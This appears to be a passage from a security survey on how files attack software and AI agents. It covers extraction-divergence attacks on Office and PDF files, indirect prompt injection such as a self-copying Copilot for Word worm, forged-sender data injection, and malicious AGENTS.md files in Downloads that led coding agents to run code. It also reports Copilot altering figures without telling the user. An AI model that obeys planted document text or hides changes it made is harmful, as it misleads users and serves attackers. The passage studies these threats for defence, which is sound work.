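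Many other plugins still used NPAPI, and browser makers eventually removed it. Chrome did so in September 2015. Firefox dropped every NPAPI plugin except Flash in March 2017, and dropped Flash in January 2021, just after Adobe ended support for it. This stopped web pages from reaching the old plugins, but organisations that relied on Java or Silverlight applications in the browser had to replace them or keep an older browser.

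### Splitting extensions by privilege

Browser extensions add functions such as blocking adverts or filling in passwords. Firefox originally gave every extension the user's full rights. Barth, Felt and colleagues (2010), in *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, studied 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that only three needed them. Nineteen used interfaces more powerful than their task required, so Firefox could not easily restrict them without breaking them.

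Barth and colleagues proposed a different design, which Chrome adopted. It divides an extension into parts:

- The content script reads and changes web pages but has few other powers.
- The core has the extension's special permissions, such as access to bookmarks, but no direct contact with the page.
- An optional native program has the user's full rights.

The content script and the core run separately and communicate through messages. A hostile page that takes over the content script still has to get the core to misuse its permissions, and a well-written core will reject such requests.

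Carlini, Felt and Wagner tested this design in 2012 by reviewing 100 Chrome extensions and found 70 vulnerabilities across 40 of them. The design mostly stopped direct attacks from web pages but was weaker against attackers on the network, who could alter scripts that extensions loaded over unencrypted connections. Carlini and colleagues concluded that banning such scripts, along with code written directly into an extension's pages, would have prevented 47 of the 50 most severe vulnerabilities.

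Messages between the parts remained a weak point. In a 2019 study of 78,315 extensions for Chrome, Firefox and Opera, Dolière Francis Somé identified 197, about one in 400, that web pages could exploit by sending them messages. The browser kept the page and the extension apart as intended, but the extension acted as a confused deputy, using its own permissions on the page's behalf.

Barth and colleagues designed Chrome's extension system for honest developers who make mistakes. It gives much less protection if the developer is malicious or if someone takes over the developer's account. In December 2024, attackers gained access to an account at the security company Cyberhaven and published a malicious version of its Chrome extension. Browsers installed the update automatically, and the new code could use the permissions that people had granted to the legitimate version.

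### Content disarm

Content disarm and reconstruction changes the file instead of restricting the program that opens it. The software parses the original and builds a new file from content considered safe, such as text, formatting and images. It leaves out macros, ActiveX controls and embedded objects. If the supplier's proposal.docx contained a live price table, the manager might receive a picture of the table. Disarm software can stop attacks that nobody has seen before because it can remove every macro, without having to identify the malicious ones as an antivirus program does.

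Disarming a file by removing its active content fails when the user needs that content. A budget workbook that relies on macros will stop working, so a company may have to exempt it, and attackers can try to make their files qualify for the same exemption. Disarm software must also be able to read the original file. IBM saw attackers send encrypted PDFs with the password in the email, which made the files hard to scan, and disarm software couldn't read them without the password either. The software's parser may also contain exploitable bugs.

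Even when disarm software rebuilds a document perfectly, it keeps the message, including any false information. A false bank account number is ordinary text, and the software can't remove it without a way to identify the correct number. Some products can strip web links, but many documents need them. The malicious PDFs that became common in 2023 often contained nothing more harmful than a link, so disarm software that preserved links would have left the harmful part in place.

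### Prompts, isolation and removal

"Enable Editing" and "Enable Content" tied a security decision to a button that people needed to click to do their work. The macro block worked better, even though users could still override it. Computer Weekly (2023) reports Proofpoint's view that the extra steps needed to override it were enough to force major changes on attackers. That is reasonable evidence for a safe default with an inconvenient exception, but weak evidence that people became better at judging files.

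Isolation worked best when people could finish their task inside it. Chrome's sandbox still let Flash play videos, but Protected View doesn't let users correct even a typing error. Microsoft tried to address this limitation with Application Guard, an isolated container where Microsoft says users could edit, print and save files without reopening them outside. Isolation also requires checking what crosses the boundary, as the extensions that handled messages carelessly showed.

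Removing a feature depends least on the user's judgement, but it meets the most resistance. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* reports that Microsoft withdrew the macro block in July 2022 after some customers complained, then quickly restored it. Removal also doesn't protect people who keep old software. In 2023, five years after Microsoft removed Equation Editor, IBM still saw the editor's flaw CVE-2017-11882 exploited more often than any other in spam documents.

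## Does the agent read the same document that the person sees?

Protected View and disarm software limit what a file can make a computer do. They mostly leave its wording unchanged because a person will read it anyway. An agent also reads the file, but through different software. If the purchasing manager opens proposal.docx in Word before she uploads it, she sees what Word displays, while the model gets the extractor's output.

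Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, calls a difference between the two an *extraction divergence*. For a file $f$, let $E(f)$ be the extractor's text and $H_R(f)$ what the application $R$ shows in its default view. The file diverges when

$$E(f) \neq H_R(f)$$

The subscript is there because Word and LibreOffice can display the same file differently. "Default view" means the printed page in Word, the sheet in Excel and the slide show in PowerPoint, so speaker notes and hidden rows count as unseen even though a user could find them. Most divergences are harmless, but a divergence matters when it changes the answer to the user's question. The risk is greatest when one person inspects the file and another acts on the model's answer.

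### Three choices in writing out a file

An extractor has to make three choices to turn the parts of an Office file into text. Li calls these selection, interpretation and serialization.

Selection means deciding which parts of the document to read. Word stores footers separately from the body text, so an extractor that reads only the body misses them. Interpretation means deciding whether to apply the rules Office uses to display stored values. Serialization means deciding what order to write everything in. A PowerPoint slide has boxes at various positions but no reading order, so the extractor must choose one, such as the order of the boxes in the file.

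Li's main example, which concerns interpretation, is a budget cell that stores 1,000,000 but appears in Excel as $1,000. The cell's number format makes Excel divide the value by a thousand for display, which is a common way to present figures in thousands. Li ran seven spreadsheet extractors on such a cell. Six returned 1,000,000, and only Apache Tika applied the format. A manager could therefore approve a budget of $1,000, and an agent could then act on a budget of $1,000,000.

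It isn't obvious whether an agent should use a cell's stored value or its displayed value. A legitimate spreadsheet headed "in thousands" might store a total of 1,000,000 and display it as 1,000. The stored value is correct, but a model that receives it along with the heading might conclude that the total is a billion. To interpret the total safely, the model needs the number and its context from the same view.

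A formula can also make the agent read a different value from the one the person sees. A cell with a formula also stores the result of an earlier calculation. In an example from *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an attacker has planted 92,874 as the stored result, but Excel recalculates the formula when it opens the file and shows 57,299. An extractor that can't calculate formulas passes on 92,874. Comparing the extractor's output with the stored result wouldn't reveal the tampering, because the two match.

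### How often extractors diverge

Li first analysed the source code of Office-reading libraries and listed the places in a file that can hold text, which the paper calls channels. Li then put a unique marker in selected channels, ran ten widely used open-source extractors on the test files, and checked which markers appeared in the output.

In 31 channels, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees. Extractors exposed hidden content in 19 of these channels and dropped visible content in the other 12. PowerPoint extractors mostly exposed hidden content. Microsoft's markitdown, for example, output nine kinds, including speaker notes and hidden slides. Word extractors mostly dropped visible content, and two of them (python-docx and unstructured) dropped six kinds, including headers, footers and footnotes.

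Liu and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, search the written standard for Office files for places where what Office displays might differ from what extraction tools return. It proposed 639 candidates, and they could build working test files for 542. In 412 of those files, Office showed the genuine value and not the planted one. In 163 of those 412, at least one of 13 extraction tools returned the planted value. After removing duplicates and out-of-scope cases, they had 21 mechanisms, with 12 in Excel, eight in Word and one in PowerPoint.

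The totals of 31 and 21 aren't comparable. Liu and colleagues looked only for planted content that reaches the model, so they didn't count a dropped footer. They also excluded speaker notes, which Li included.

Together, the two studies show why it is hard to choose a "safer" extractor. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, python-docx returned the planted text for only one of eight Word mechanisms, while markitdown returned it for 17 of the 21 mechanisms across all three formats. But python-docx exposes less planted text because it reads less of the document, and in Li's tests it was one of the libraries that dropped six kinds of visible content.

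### Five attacks on eight products

Li then built five attacks and tried each one ten times on each of eight products, as deployed in October 2026. Four were chat assistants (Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and four were coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot CLI and Google's Antigravity). An attack succeeded if the answer adopted the attacker's version without mentioning any discrepancy.

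| Attack | What a person sees | What the extractor may return | Successes, chat assistants (of 40) | Successes, coding agents (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden claim | No security certification | A false certification | 30 | 22 |
| Omitted content | A footer with a pressure limit | No limit | 16 | 30 |
| Number format | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 40 | 30 |
| Changed reading order | "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | 35 | 5 |
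| Hidden part of a word | "authorized" | "unauthorized" | 29 | 20 |

The attacks succeeded in 257 of 400 trials (64%) and misled Gemini every time. Claude Code and Antigravity did best, and were misled in 12 and 11 of their 50 trials, respectively. But each was misled in all ten trials of one attack, the number format for Claude Code and the omitted footer for Antigravity.

These percentages are rough. Li used only a few documents for each attack, so the ten trials are better evidence of repeatability than of how the results hold across the variety of files people receive. The two columns also come from different requests, since the chat assistants had to summarize the file, while the coding agents got a task suited to each document, such as stating the total on an invoice. The omission result for chat assistants is the hardest to interpret because a summary can omit a footer for ordinary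 reasons.

A second experiment avoids most of these problems. Li gave three models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4) only extracted text and a direct question, such as what the maximum safe pressure is. The experiment covered every attack except the changed reading order, whose result depends too much on the extractor. All three models gave the attacker's answer in every trial with markitdown's text from the crafted files, but were always right with text from clean versions of the same files.

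Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items, and they added up because the extractor had ignored the number format in those too. Careful reasoning doesn't help much to catch this kind of error when all the evidence has come through the same extractor.

### The ingestion path and the model

In the larger test, Liu and colleagues made ten documents for each of their 21 mechanisms from excerpts of financial reports and planted one false fact in each document. They submitted these 210 documents ten times to each of four programming interfaces (APIs) that accept Office files, for 8,400 trials in total. The share of answers that repeated the planted fact as true ranged from 48% for GLM 5.2 to 76% for Kimi K2.6. The range was similar, 52% to 76%, for seven web chatbots that received each document once.

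The planted fact never appeared in 840 control trials that used matching documents without it. These averages weight every mechanism equally, regardless of how common it is in real files, so they don't estimate how often an office worker would get a wrong answer.

All ten trials also had the same outcome for 826 of the 840 pairs of document and API. If the outcomes depended on how the model interpreted uncertain evidence in each trial, they would probably vary more. The more likely cause is the *ingestion path*, the software that turns a file into what the model receives, with its particular versions and settings.

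Several comparisons suggest that what an agent reads depends on the software that opens the file, not only on the model. Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are Claude models of very different ability, but they read Office files through the same document skill, and all three repeated planted facts for the same 16 of 21 mechanisms. GLM 5.2 repeated planted facts for five more mechanisms in its web chat than through its API, although the vendor gives the same model name for both. One version of the converter pandoc missed a text box placed off the page, and a later version returned it. File type can also change how a file is read. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Enterprise normally extracts text from .docx files but opens .xlsx files with its code interpreter.

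Coding agents choose their own tools for reading a file, and Li found that the result depended on how thoroughly they inspected it, not on which model they used. Codex and Copilot CLI relied on standard extraction and failed in more than 80% of trials. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the file and inspected its parts, and failed in fewer than 25%, even though Antigravity uses a smaller model than Claude Code. In Notion, a document application that lets users switch models, the attacks always worked with Kimi K3 and never with Grok 4.6. Both started with extracted text, but Grok also had a vision model look at the rendered document.

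### Split-view PDFs

The text an agent extracts from a PDF can differ from what a person sees, for partly different reasons than in Office files. A PDF page consists of instructions for drawing shapes at given positions. For searching and copying, the file can also contain a table that maps each shape to a letter, but the table need not match the shapes. A page can therefore show one word while an extractor returns another, even without hidden text. In Office files, differences more often arise because the file stores one thing in several forms, such as a formula, its last result and a display format, whereas a finished PDF normally contains only the number drawn on the page. Hidden text and undefined reading order are problems in both formats.

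The problem is older than language models. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) traces it to PDF Mirage, an earlier attack that gave online services different text from what people saw. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, made the first large catalogue of such gaps for PDFs sent to language models. It has 25 entries in four families:

- Eleven hide text from the reader but leave it in the file.
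- Eight rely on missing or unusual font information, so extractors have to guess the letters.
- Three declare replacement text that differs from the visible letters.
- Three store visible text in an order that differs from how a person would read it.

Liu and Ming built a small test file for each of the 25 gaps and ran the files through 16 PDF programs and extraction systems. Every gap affected at least one of them. Adobe Acrobat was the most consistent of the ten programs that both display and extract text, but its extracted text still differed from what it displayed for nine of the gaps.

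They then tested seven commercial services through their APIs, using models available in March 2026. Gemini 3 had the fewest exposed gaps, with 12, and GPT-5.4 had the most, with 21. A gap counted as exposed if it worked even once in ten trials, but 161 of the 169 successful combinations of gap, service and type of task worked at least eight times. In 1,260 control runs without the gaps, no model gave the attacker's answer.

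As with Office files, the result depended on how the model was accessed. GPT-5.4 had 17 exposed gaps instead of 21 when Liu and Ming used it through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 15 through its API and 19 in web chat, so a company can't assume that a test of one product covers the other.

### Why filters miss these files

A filter for malicious instructions checks for text that tells the model what to do. Hidden text can contain such instructions, but the attacks by Li and by Liu and colleagues don't need them. Neither a false certification nor the number 1,000,000 is an instruction, and an attack that removes a footer adds nothing for the filter to examine.

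Filters for hidden text can catch some of these files. *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on hidden prompts, argues that a detector shouldn't depend on how the text was hidden, because there are so many ways to hide it. Liu and Ming's results support this. OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor with built-in safety filters, blocked text of almost no size but let through most of the other hiding methods. Kimi's service usually removed a whole hidden paragraph but often kept a few hidden characters attached to a visible answer. These filters can't help when the visible letters have misleading labels, because there is no hidden text to remove.

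Another possibility is to search for the unusual structures that can make what the agent reads differ from what the person sees. Liu and colleagues found 16 of their 21 structures in fewer than 2% of ordinary files, and suggest using those as warning signs. But how rare a structure is depends on which files are sampled. Hidden sheets were among the rare structures in their sample, while Li found them in 6% of spreadsheets from public collections. Some of the structures that Li's attacks use are too common to serve as warning signs, since 71% of the presentations had speaker notes and 56% of the Word documents had footers.

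PDFs pose a similar problem. Liu and Ming's scanner raised a high-confidence font warning for 6.8% of academic papers. They inspected 30 of these warnings and found them all harmless, mostly by-products of academic typesetting software. They recommend using the scanner to decide which files need a closer look, not to block them.

### Rendering pages as images

A more direct remedy is to render each page as an image and have the model read only the image. Text that doesn't appear on the page then can't reach the model. Gemini's web chat seems to have done this with short PDFs. None of the 25 gaps worked there, while 12 worked through the API. Liu and Ming inferred the method from the chat's behaviour because they couldn't see its software.

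OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs both send the model images of a PDF's pages together with the extracted text. GPT-5.4 still had 21 exposed gaps in the API tests, and Sonnet 4.6 had 15. Adding a correct image to misleading text doesn't reliably make a model notice the conflict.

Agents often receive only the extracted text of Office files. OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ* says that ChatGPT reads PDFs visually only in its Enterprise version, and that for other plans and other document files it extracts the text and discards images. Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude* says that among files stored in a project, only some PDFs get more than text extraction.

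Hosts probably extract text instead of rendering pages mainly to save money. Li estimates that extracting text is about a hundred times cheaper than rendering a document and having a vision model read it, and each extra page adds another image. Hosts therefore have an incentive to render short files and extract text from long ones. Liu and Ming tested Gemini's web chat by adding harmless pages before the attack. At 40 and 80 pages, still none of the 25 gaps worked. At 120 pages, 21 did, and the user saw no notice that the system had changed how it read the file. The experiment doesn't prove that cost was the reason for the change, but an attacker could use a longer file without knowing why it works.

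Using images also introduces errors, because the vision model can misread a page and rendering programs don't always display a document as Office does. One of the two programs Li used misread the number format in the budget example, so even a correct reading of its image would have given the wrong total.

### Prism

Li's own defence, Prism, avoids rendering wherever it can. The Office standard fixes most of what a person sees, including whether text is hidden and how a number format changes a value. A program can therefore work these things out from the file's markup without drawing anything. Prism builds its version of the human view, $C(f)$, in five steps:

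$$C(f) = \text{serialize}(\text{order}(\text{display}(\text{visible}(\text{atoms}(f)))))$$

Starting from the innermost step, it collects every piece of text in the file, removes what the default view hides, applies the display formats, puts the remaining pieces in order and joins them. In the budget example, applying the display format turns 1,000,000 into 1,000.

However, the standard doesn't always determine where a floating box appears, because its position can depend on how an application breaks lines and pages. In these cases, Prism renders the document with two programs, LibreOffice and Apple Quick Look, and has a vision model transcribe each image. If both transcripts have the text in the same order, Prism uses that order. Otherwise, it marks the passage as ambiguous.

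Prism corrected all five attacks. Li then made 28 more crafted documents, seven for each attack except the changed reading order, and gave them to the same three models. All 84 answers were wrong with ordinary extraction, and none were wrong with Prism. This is good evidence that Prism doesn't depend on particular wording or values, but weaker evidence about new kinds of divergence. The same researcher designed the attacks and the defence, and the extra documents reuse the mechanisms Prism was built for. For example, the formatting tests varied number formats but not formulas, so they don't show whether Prism would catch the planted 92,874.

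Li tested reading order on 26 slide layouts. Prism found the intended order in all 14 that had only one sensible order, including eight attacks. The other 12 had features such as overlapping or rotated boxes, and the two rendering programs disagreed on only one of them. Both programs could make the same mistake, though, so agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

The speed depends heavily on the type of file:

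| Method | Average time per document |
|---|---|
| Prism, markup only | 0.5 milliseconds |
| markitdown | 63 milliseconds |
| Prism, with rendering | 12 seconds |

By Li's estimate, about 4% of spreadsheets and 21% of Word documents would need rendering, but so would almost every presentation.

Some documents have no single correct reading. Li describes a paragraph that says "the contract is valid", with a floating box containing the word "not". Depending on where an application places the box, a person may read that the contract is valid or that it is not. Prism can only report the ambiguity. Very small text got past Prism's markup reader, and Li has not yet tested whether the image reader would handle it correctly. The markup reader also doesn't yet cover text in Excel charts or PowerPoint slides.

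Prism can replace a host's extractor or check its output. Checking suits coding agents better because they choose their own tools for opening files. As a checker, Prism flagged five of 193 harmless documents, though several of these contained real differences, such as text outside the visible slide. To avoid more false alarms, the checker ignores changes in the order of whole lines, so it would miss a reversed clause if each of the clause's boxes formed a separate line.

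A model given only the default view can't help a user who wants a summary of the speaker notes or an answer that depends on exchange rates in a hidden sheet. Liu and colleagues suggest that extractors could keep such text but label where it came from, so that a model could give a hidden cell less weight than the visible page. They haven't built or tested this.

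## How does text in a document become an instruction to the agent?

The inflated budget in the spreadsheet gave the model a wrong number but didn't otherwise change its behaviour. Text in a document can also direct the agent's actions. If the supplier writes in proposal.docx that any comparison of the two contracts must also be sent to the supplier's contracts desk, the agent may add the desk's address to the manager's email.

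Greshake and colleagues named this attack indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). It is indirect because the attacker leaves text where an application will retrieve it instead of talking to the model. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built with GPT-4. The possible consequences they listed included data theft and injections that spread from one victim to another.

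The basic weakness is the same today, but agents can do more than Bing Chat could, such as edit files, send mail and run programs. Attacks have also reached widely used office products. EchoLeak extracted private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through an email. Researchers have found that the planted text doesn't need to contain an instruction.

### From a sentence to a tool call

The supplier's sentence first has to reach the model's context. The manager might upload the file herself, or the agent might find it while searching her storage. (A plugin's maker can get text there through a tool description, without any document.)

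The sentence then has to look like part of the agent's task. Real contracts say who must receive notices, so a line about who should receive the comparison fits well, unlike a line about cryptocurrency.

An experiment with README files, which explain how to set up software, shows how well this kind of disguise can work. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes how researchers added a malicious step to 500 of these files. The step looked like routine installation but sent private files to an outside server. Coding agents carried it out about 84% of the time when it was worded as a direct command, and less often when it was worded as a suggestion. Fifteen people also reviewed some of the files for anything unusual, and none identified the malicious step. The agents complied so often partly because setting up software means following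 the README, which gives its instructions more authority than those in a supplier's proposal.

Next, the text has to change what the agent does. An agent's plan usually has no protected place of its own. It is whatever the model writes about its next steps, and it sits in the same context as the contract and the proposal. If $H$ is everything else in the context, $x$ is the planted sentence and $c$ is the tool call the attacker wants, the attacker needs

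$$P(c \mid H, x) > P(c \mid H)$$

by enough that the model actually writes $c$. The model doesn't have to confuse the supplier with its user for this to happen. Once it has written "send a copy to the contracts desk" as its next step, the host adds that line to the context too, and later steps start from a plan that already includes the attacker's aim.

Finally, the host has to carry out the call. The manager is allowed to email anyone, so her mail connector accepts the extra recipient, and the agent becomes a confused deputy.

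Most experiments put the text directly into the agent's context, so their success rates don't measure how often an agent would encounter that text in ordinary work.

### A Word document that copied its instructions

In *Context Collapse, Part 3*, Måløy (2026) hid instructions in a market analysis and had Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, use the analysis as source material for a financial report. Copilot halved every figure in the report and copied the hidden instructions into the new file, but mentioned neither change.

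The hidden text was white and small, so a reader would see only blank space. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026), Word removes colour and font size before it sends a document's text to the model. The user didn't have to attach the file. In one test, Copilot searched OneDrive for a quarterly report, found the malicious analysis outside the folder with the other sources, and used it as well.

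Måløy then started a second session with only the altered first-quarter report attached. Copilot halved the figures in the second-quarter draft and copied the instructions again. The file containing the instructions now came from inside the company, so a rule to distrust outside documents wouldn't catch it. It would normally have no Mark of the Web either, since it never came from the internet.

Willison (2026) notes that hidden white text is common, even in job applications, but that Måløy's example was the first he had seen that was designed to copy itself. Måløy describes his case more narrowly, as among the first in a mainstream office suite, and cites Morris II, an earlier demonstration of self-copying prompts in email assistants.

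The instructions can't spread without help, because someone has to use the infected file in another Copilot drafting or editing session. Suppose each infected file becomes source material for $n$ later documents on average, and Copilot copies the instructions with probability $q$. Each carrier then produces

$$R = nq$$

new ones, and the number of carriers grows only if $R$ is greater than one. A report that feeds five others would pass that threshold if copying worked more than a fifth of the time, while a letter that nobody reuses never would. Two successful copies in a row show that $q$ is above zero, but they say little about $R$ in a real company. The Hacker News adds that the disclosure reports no use by real attackers.

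Måløy reported the attack on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. In early April, a new editing feature blocked his original wording, but different instructions worked within days. On 14 July, Microsoft moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy reproduced the attack on GPT-5.6 the next day. He published his account on 28 July without the exact text of the instructions.

According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, Microsoft replied that it blocks malicious instructions at "multiple points". It advised customers to be cautious with unknown content and to review what Copilot produces.

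Måløy doubts that better detection can prevent these attacks, because a model has to read a text to judge whether it is an attack, and by then the text is already influencing its judgement. Screening the text beforehand would require a program roughly as capable as the model it protects, he argues in iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. This is a good argument against relying on detection alone, but it doesn't show that every defence would fail. Microsoft's two fixes blocked certain wording and changed the model, and neither limited what text from a source document could affect.

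### False data without an order

Suppose the manager asks her agent to accept any changes that her legal department has approved by email. The mail tool returns each message with a sender, which the mail system records, and a body, which the sender writes. The supplier emails her a message whose body imitates the layout of a second message, in which the legal department appears to approve the changes. The model may read this single email as two messages and take the second to be from the legal department, even though the mail system recorded only the supplier as the sender.

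Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call this agent data injection. They divide the context into instructions $I$, trusted data $D_T$ (such as the recorded sender) and untrusted data $D_U$ (such as the body). The attacker adds text $D_A$ to the untrusted part, which they write as $D_U \| D_A$. When the attacker's text is an order and the attack works, the model responds almost as if that text were part of its instructions:

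$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

With agent data injection, it responds almost as if the text were part of the trusted data:

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

An ordinary lie is different from both. If the supplier emails a false delivery date, the manager can discount it because she knows who wrote it. In agent data injection, the attacker forges the information she would use to decide whom to believe.

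A language model has to estimate where one message ends and the next begins, whereas a database reliably treats an attacker's punctuation as plain text once a program has marked it that way. Choi and colleagues found that imitations of these boundaries could fool models even when the tool had marked the punctuation correctly. Across six models, the imitations succeeded in 31% to 43% of tests with JSON, a common format for tool results, and 33% to 100% of tests with web pages.

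The attack also worked on real products. On a shopping site, a planted review imitated the entry for a harmless button but carried the label of the "Buy Now" button, so the agent bought something when asked only to summarise reviews. This worked on three web agents, including Claude in Chrome, but failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives the parts of a page random labels that an attacker can't easily predict. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) ran a stranger's command because it seemed to come from the project's maintainer. They also accepted malicious code into a project after reading a forged record of a code review that never happened. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged reports of the attacks.

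Måløy had used a similar forgery earlier in 2026. According to iTnews, a made-up tool result in an email led Outlook's Copilot to report that the organisation was under cyberattack.

False data is harder to recognise than an order. A filter that looks for commands may find none, as with the inflated budget. A second model that compares the agent's actions with the user's request will find a match, since the manager did ask the agent to accept approved changes. Asking the user for approval may not help either. The coding agents asked before running commands, but the explanation they displayed was based on the forged data, so a developer would have had to open the original page to notice the forgery.

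Choi and colleagues tested existing defences and found that injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while injected data succeeded up to 50%. The gap is probably partly because developers built those defences to stop instructions. Filters trained on forged senders and tool results might stop more injected data.

### Files that are meant to instruct agents

Some files, unlike a contract, are meant to instruct the agent. Developers put a plain text file called AGENTS.md in a project's folder to tell coding agents how to work on the project, such as which tests to run. Claude Code uses an equivalent called CLAUDE.md. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that agents treat these files as trusted context by design. Even a system that perfectly separated instructions from data would still treat AGENTS.md as instructions, whoever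 wrote it.

In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported that someone had exploited this trust. According to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), Forever's software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious software package. The company traced the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, but nobody knew how the file had got there.

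According to Forever, Downloads is the one folder where a website can save a file without a click or the user's permission. Operating systems prompt the user before running a program from the internet, but those checks don't cover text files because they don't run. Once an agent starts working in the folder, though, a text file there has much the same effect as a program.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever found a file aimed at OpenAI's Codex. The file was long and read like dull engineering guidelines, which mattered because Codex refuses a short request to install the package. In Forever's later tests, which mostly replaced the attacker's code with a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, Codex ran the code in more than 90% of attempts. Codex also changed settings for the whole computer,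 so later sessions in other folders would run the attacker's command too.

The researchers wrote their own file to test Claude Code. It presented a settings change as part of a company's internal network, but the change sent the agent's traffic, including the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code made the change about half the time. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* attributes token theft to the file on the customer's machine, but Help Net Security's fuller account reports it only in the researchers' test.

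The attack also requires someone to run an agent in the Downloads folder, which is apparently common. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that, according to Forever, half of the company's customers do so at least occasionally, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. These are customers of one company that sells protection for agents, so the share elsewhere could be quite different.

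Forever itself says that OpenAI and Anthropic have no bug to patch. It compares an agent that obeys the AGENTS.md in its folder to a browser that displays a phishing page, because both are working as designed. In an earlier case, NVIDIA's security team built a malicious software library that wrote its own AGENTS.md, which made Codex slow down a program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI took a related position, concluding that the attack added little risk beyond that of the malicious library, according to the AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page.

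That reasoning is fairly convincing for NVIDIA's case, where the attacker could already run code on the machine. It is weaker for the Downloads folder, where the attacker may start with only a web page. Even if agents should generally obey AGENTS.md, perhaps they should not obey every copy. Codex already follows the file only in folders it trusts, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there, and anyone could have written the files that arrive later. Office's trusted documents had a similar weakness, since one click to edit a file could exempt it from Protected View the next time.

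Project folders can also contain settings files that make the editor run code, with no model involved. Google Cloud describes one in a fake coding challenge that it linked to a known group of attackers. Security engines missed it for several days.

### How common injections are

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. They then reviewed the matches, mostly in groups, to remove tutorials and news articles that only discussed prompt injection.

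Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. They appeared on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million addresses. The researchers added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. These additions help show what people write in injections but not how common injections are, because the researchers retrieved only records that matched their phrases.

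The table groups all 15,387 by aim. Some have more than one, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random numbers or endless text |
| Protect data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't reuse personal or copyrighted material |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale word in the reply |
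| Replace the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Do something unrelated |
| Influence reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product or cite this page |
| Extract data | 13 | 10 | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets |

In the Common Crawl sample, the site's own operator wrote about 81% of the injections, often to keep out programs that copy web pages, so most involved no break-in. Visitors' comments accounted for under 2%.

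The search method probably makes injections look cruder than they are. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found are direct attempts to override the model's task, but they had searched for phrases that do this. That search would usually have missed a forged email sender or an injection disguised as an installation step. The study covers web pages, so it gives no rate for Word files, spreadsheets or PDFs.

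Finding an injection doesn't show that any agent followed it. To test this, the researchers ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure, which can show that a sentence came from a hidden comment rather than the article. An extractor that discards structure may therefore make injections more effective. Because the models were only summarising, the trials are weak evidence of how often an injection would lead to a harmful tool call.

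The security company Forcepoint found ten injections on web pages with more specific aims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes five of them. Two are fairly mild, with one telling the AI not to answer questions about the page and the other telling it to credit a named consultant. The other three are meant to delete files, obtain a secret key and send $5,000 through PayPal. Forcepoint's researcher infers from the exact amount and payment instructions that the PayPal text was a real attack rather than a probe. This is plausible evidence of intent, but the article doesn't report that any agent made the payment.

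The AGENTS.md case is stronger evidence of success outside a laboratory, because a customer's agent had begun installing the package when Forever's software stopped it. This account comes from Forever itself. According to Clubic, the news site Bleeping Computer independently confirmed one part, that a web page could save a harmless test file to the Downloads folder.

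## Can a file break out of the software that processes it?

A file can attack the software that opens it, as documents aimed at Equation Editor did. Such an attack does not need to influence the model, as planted instructions and forged senders do. If it targets the software that extracts the file's text, it happens before the model reads anything, so even a model that recognised every prompt injection could not prevent it.

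The file can cause trouble again when the agent runs a program on it. That program runs in a sandbox, but in 2026 researchers found ways to escape the sandboxes around two of Microsoft's agents.

### External entities in Apache Tika

Apache Tika is an open-source program that extracts text from many kinds of files. Versions 1.13 to 3.2.1 had a flaw in how they read XML, a text format that uses labels to mark the parts of a document. Word files consist largely of XML, and some PDF forms contain it in a format called XFA.

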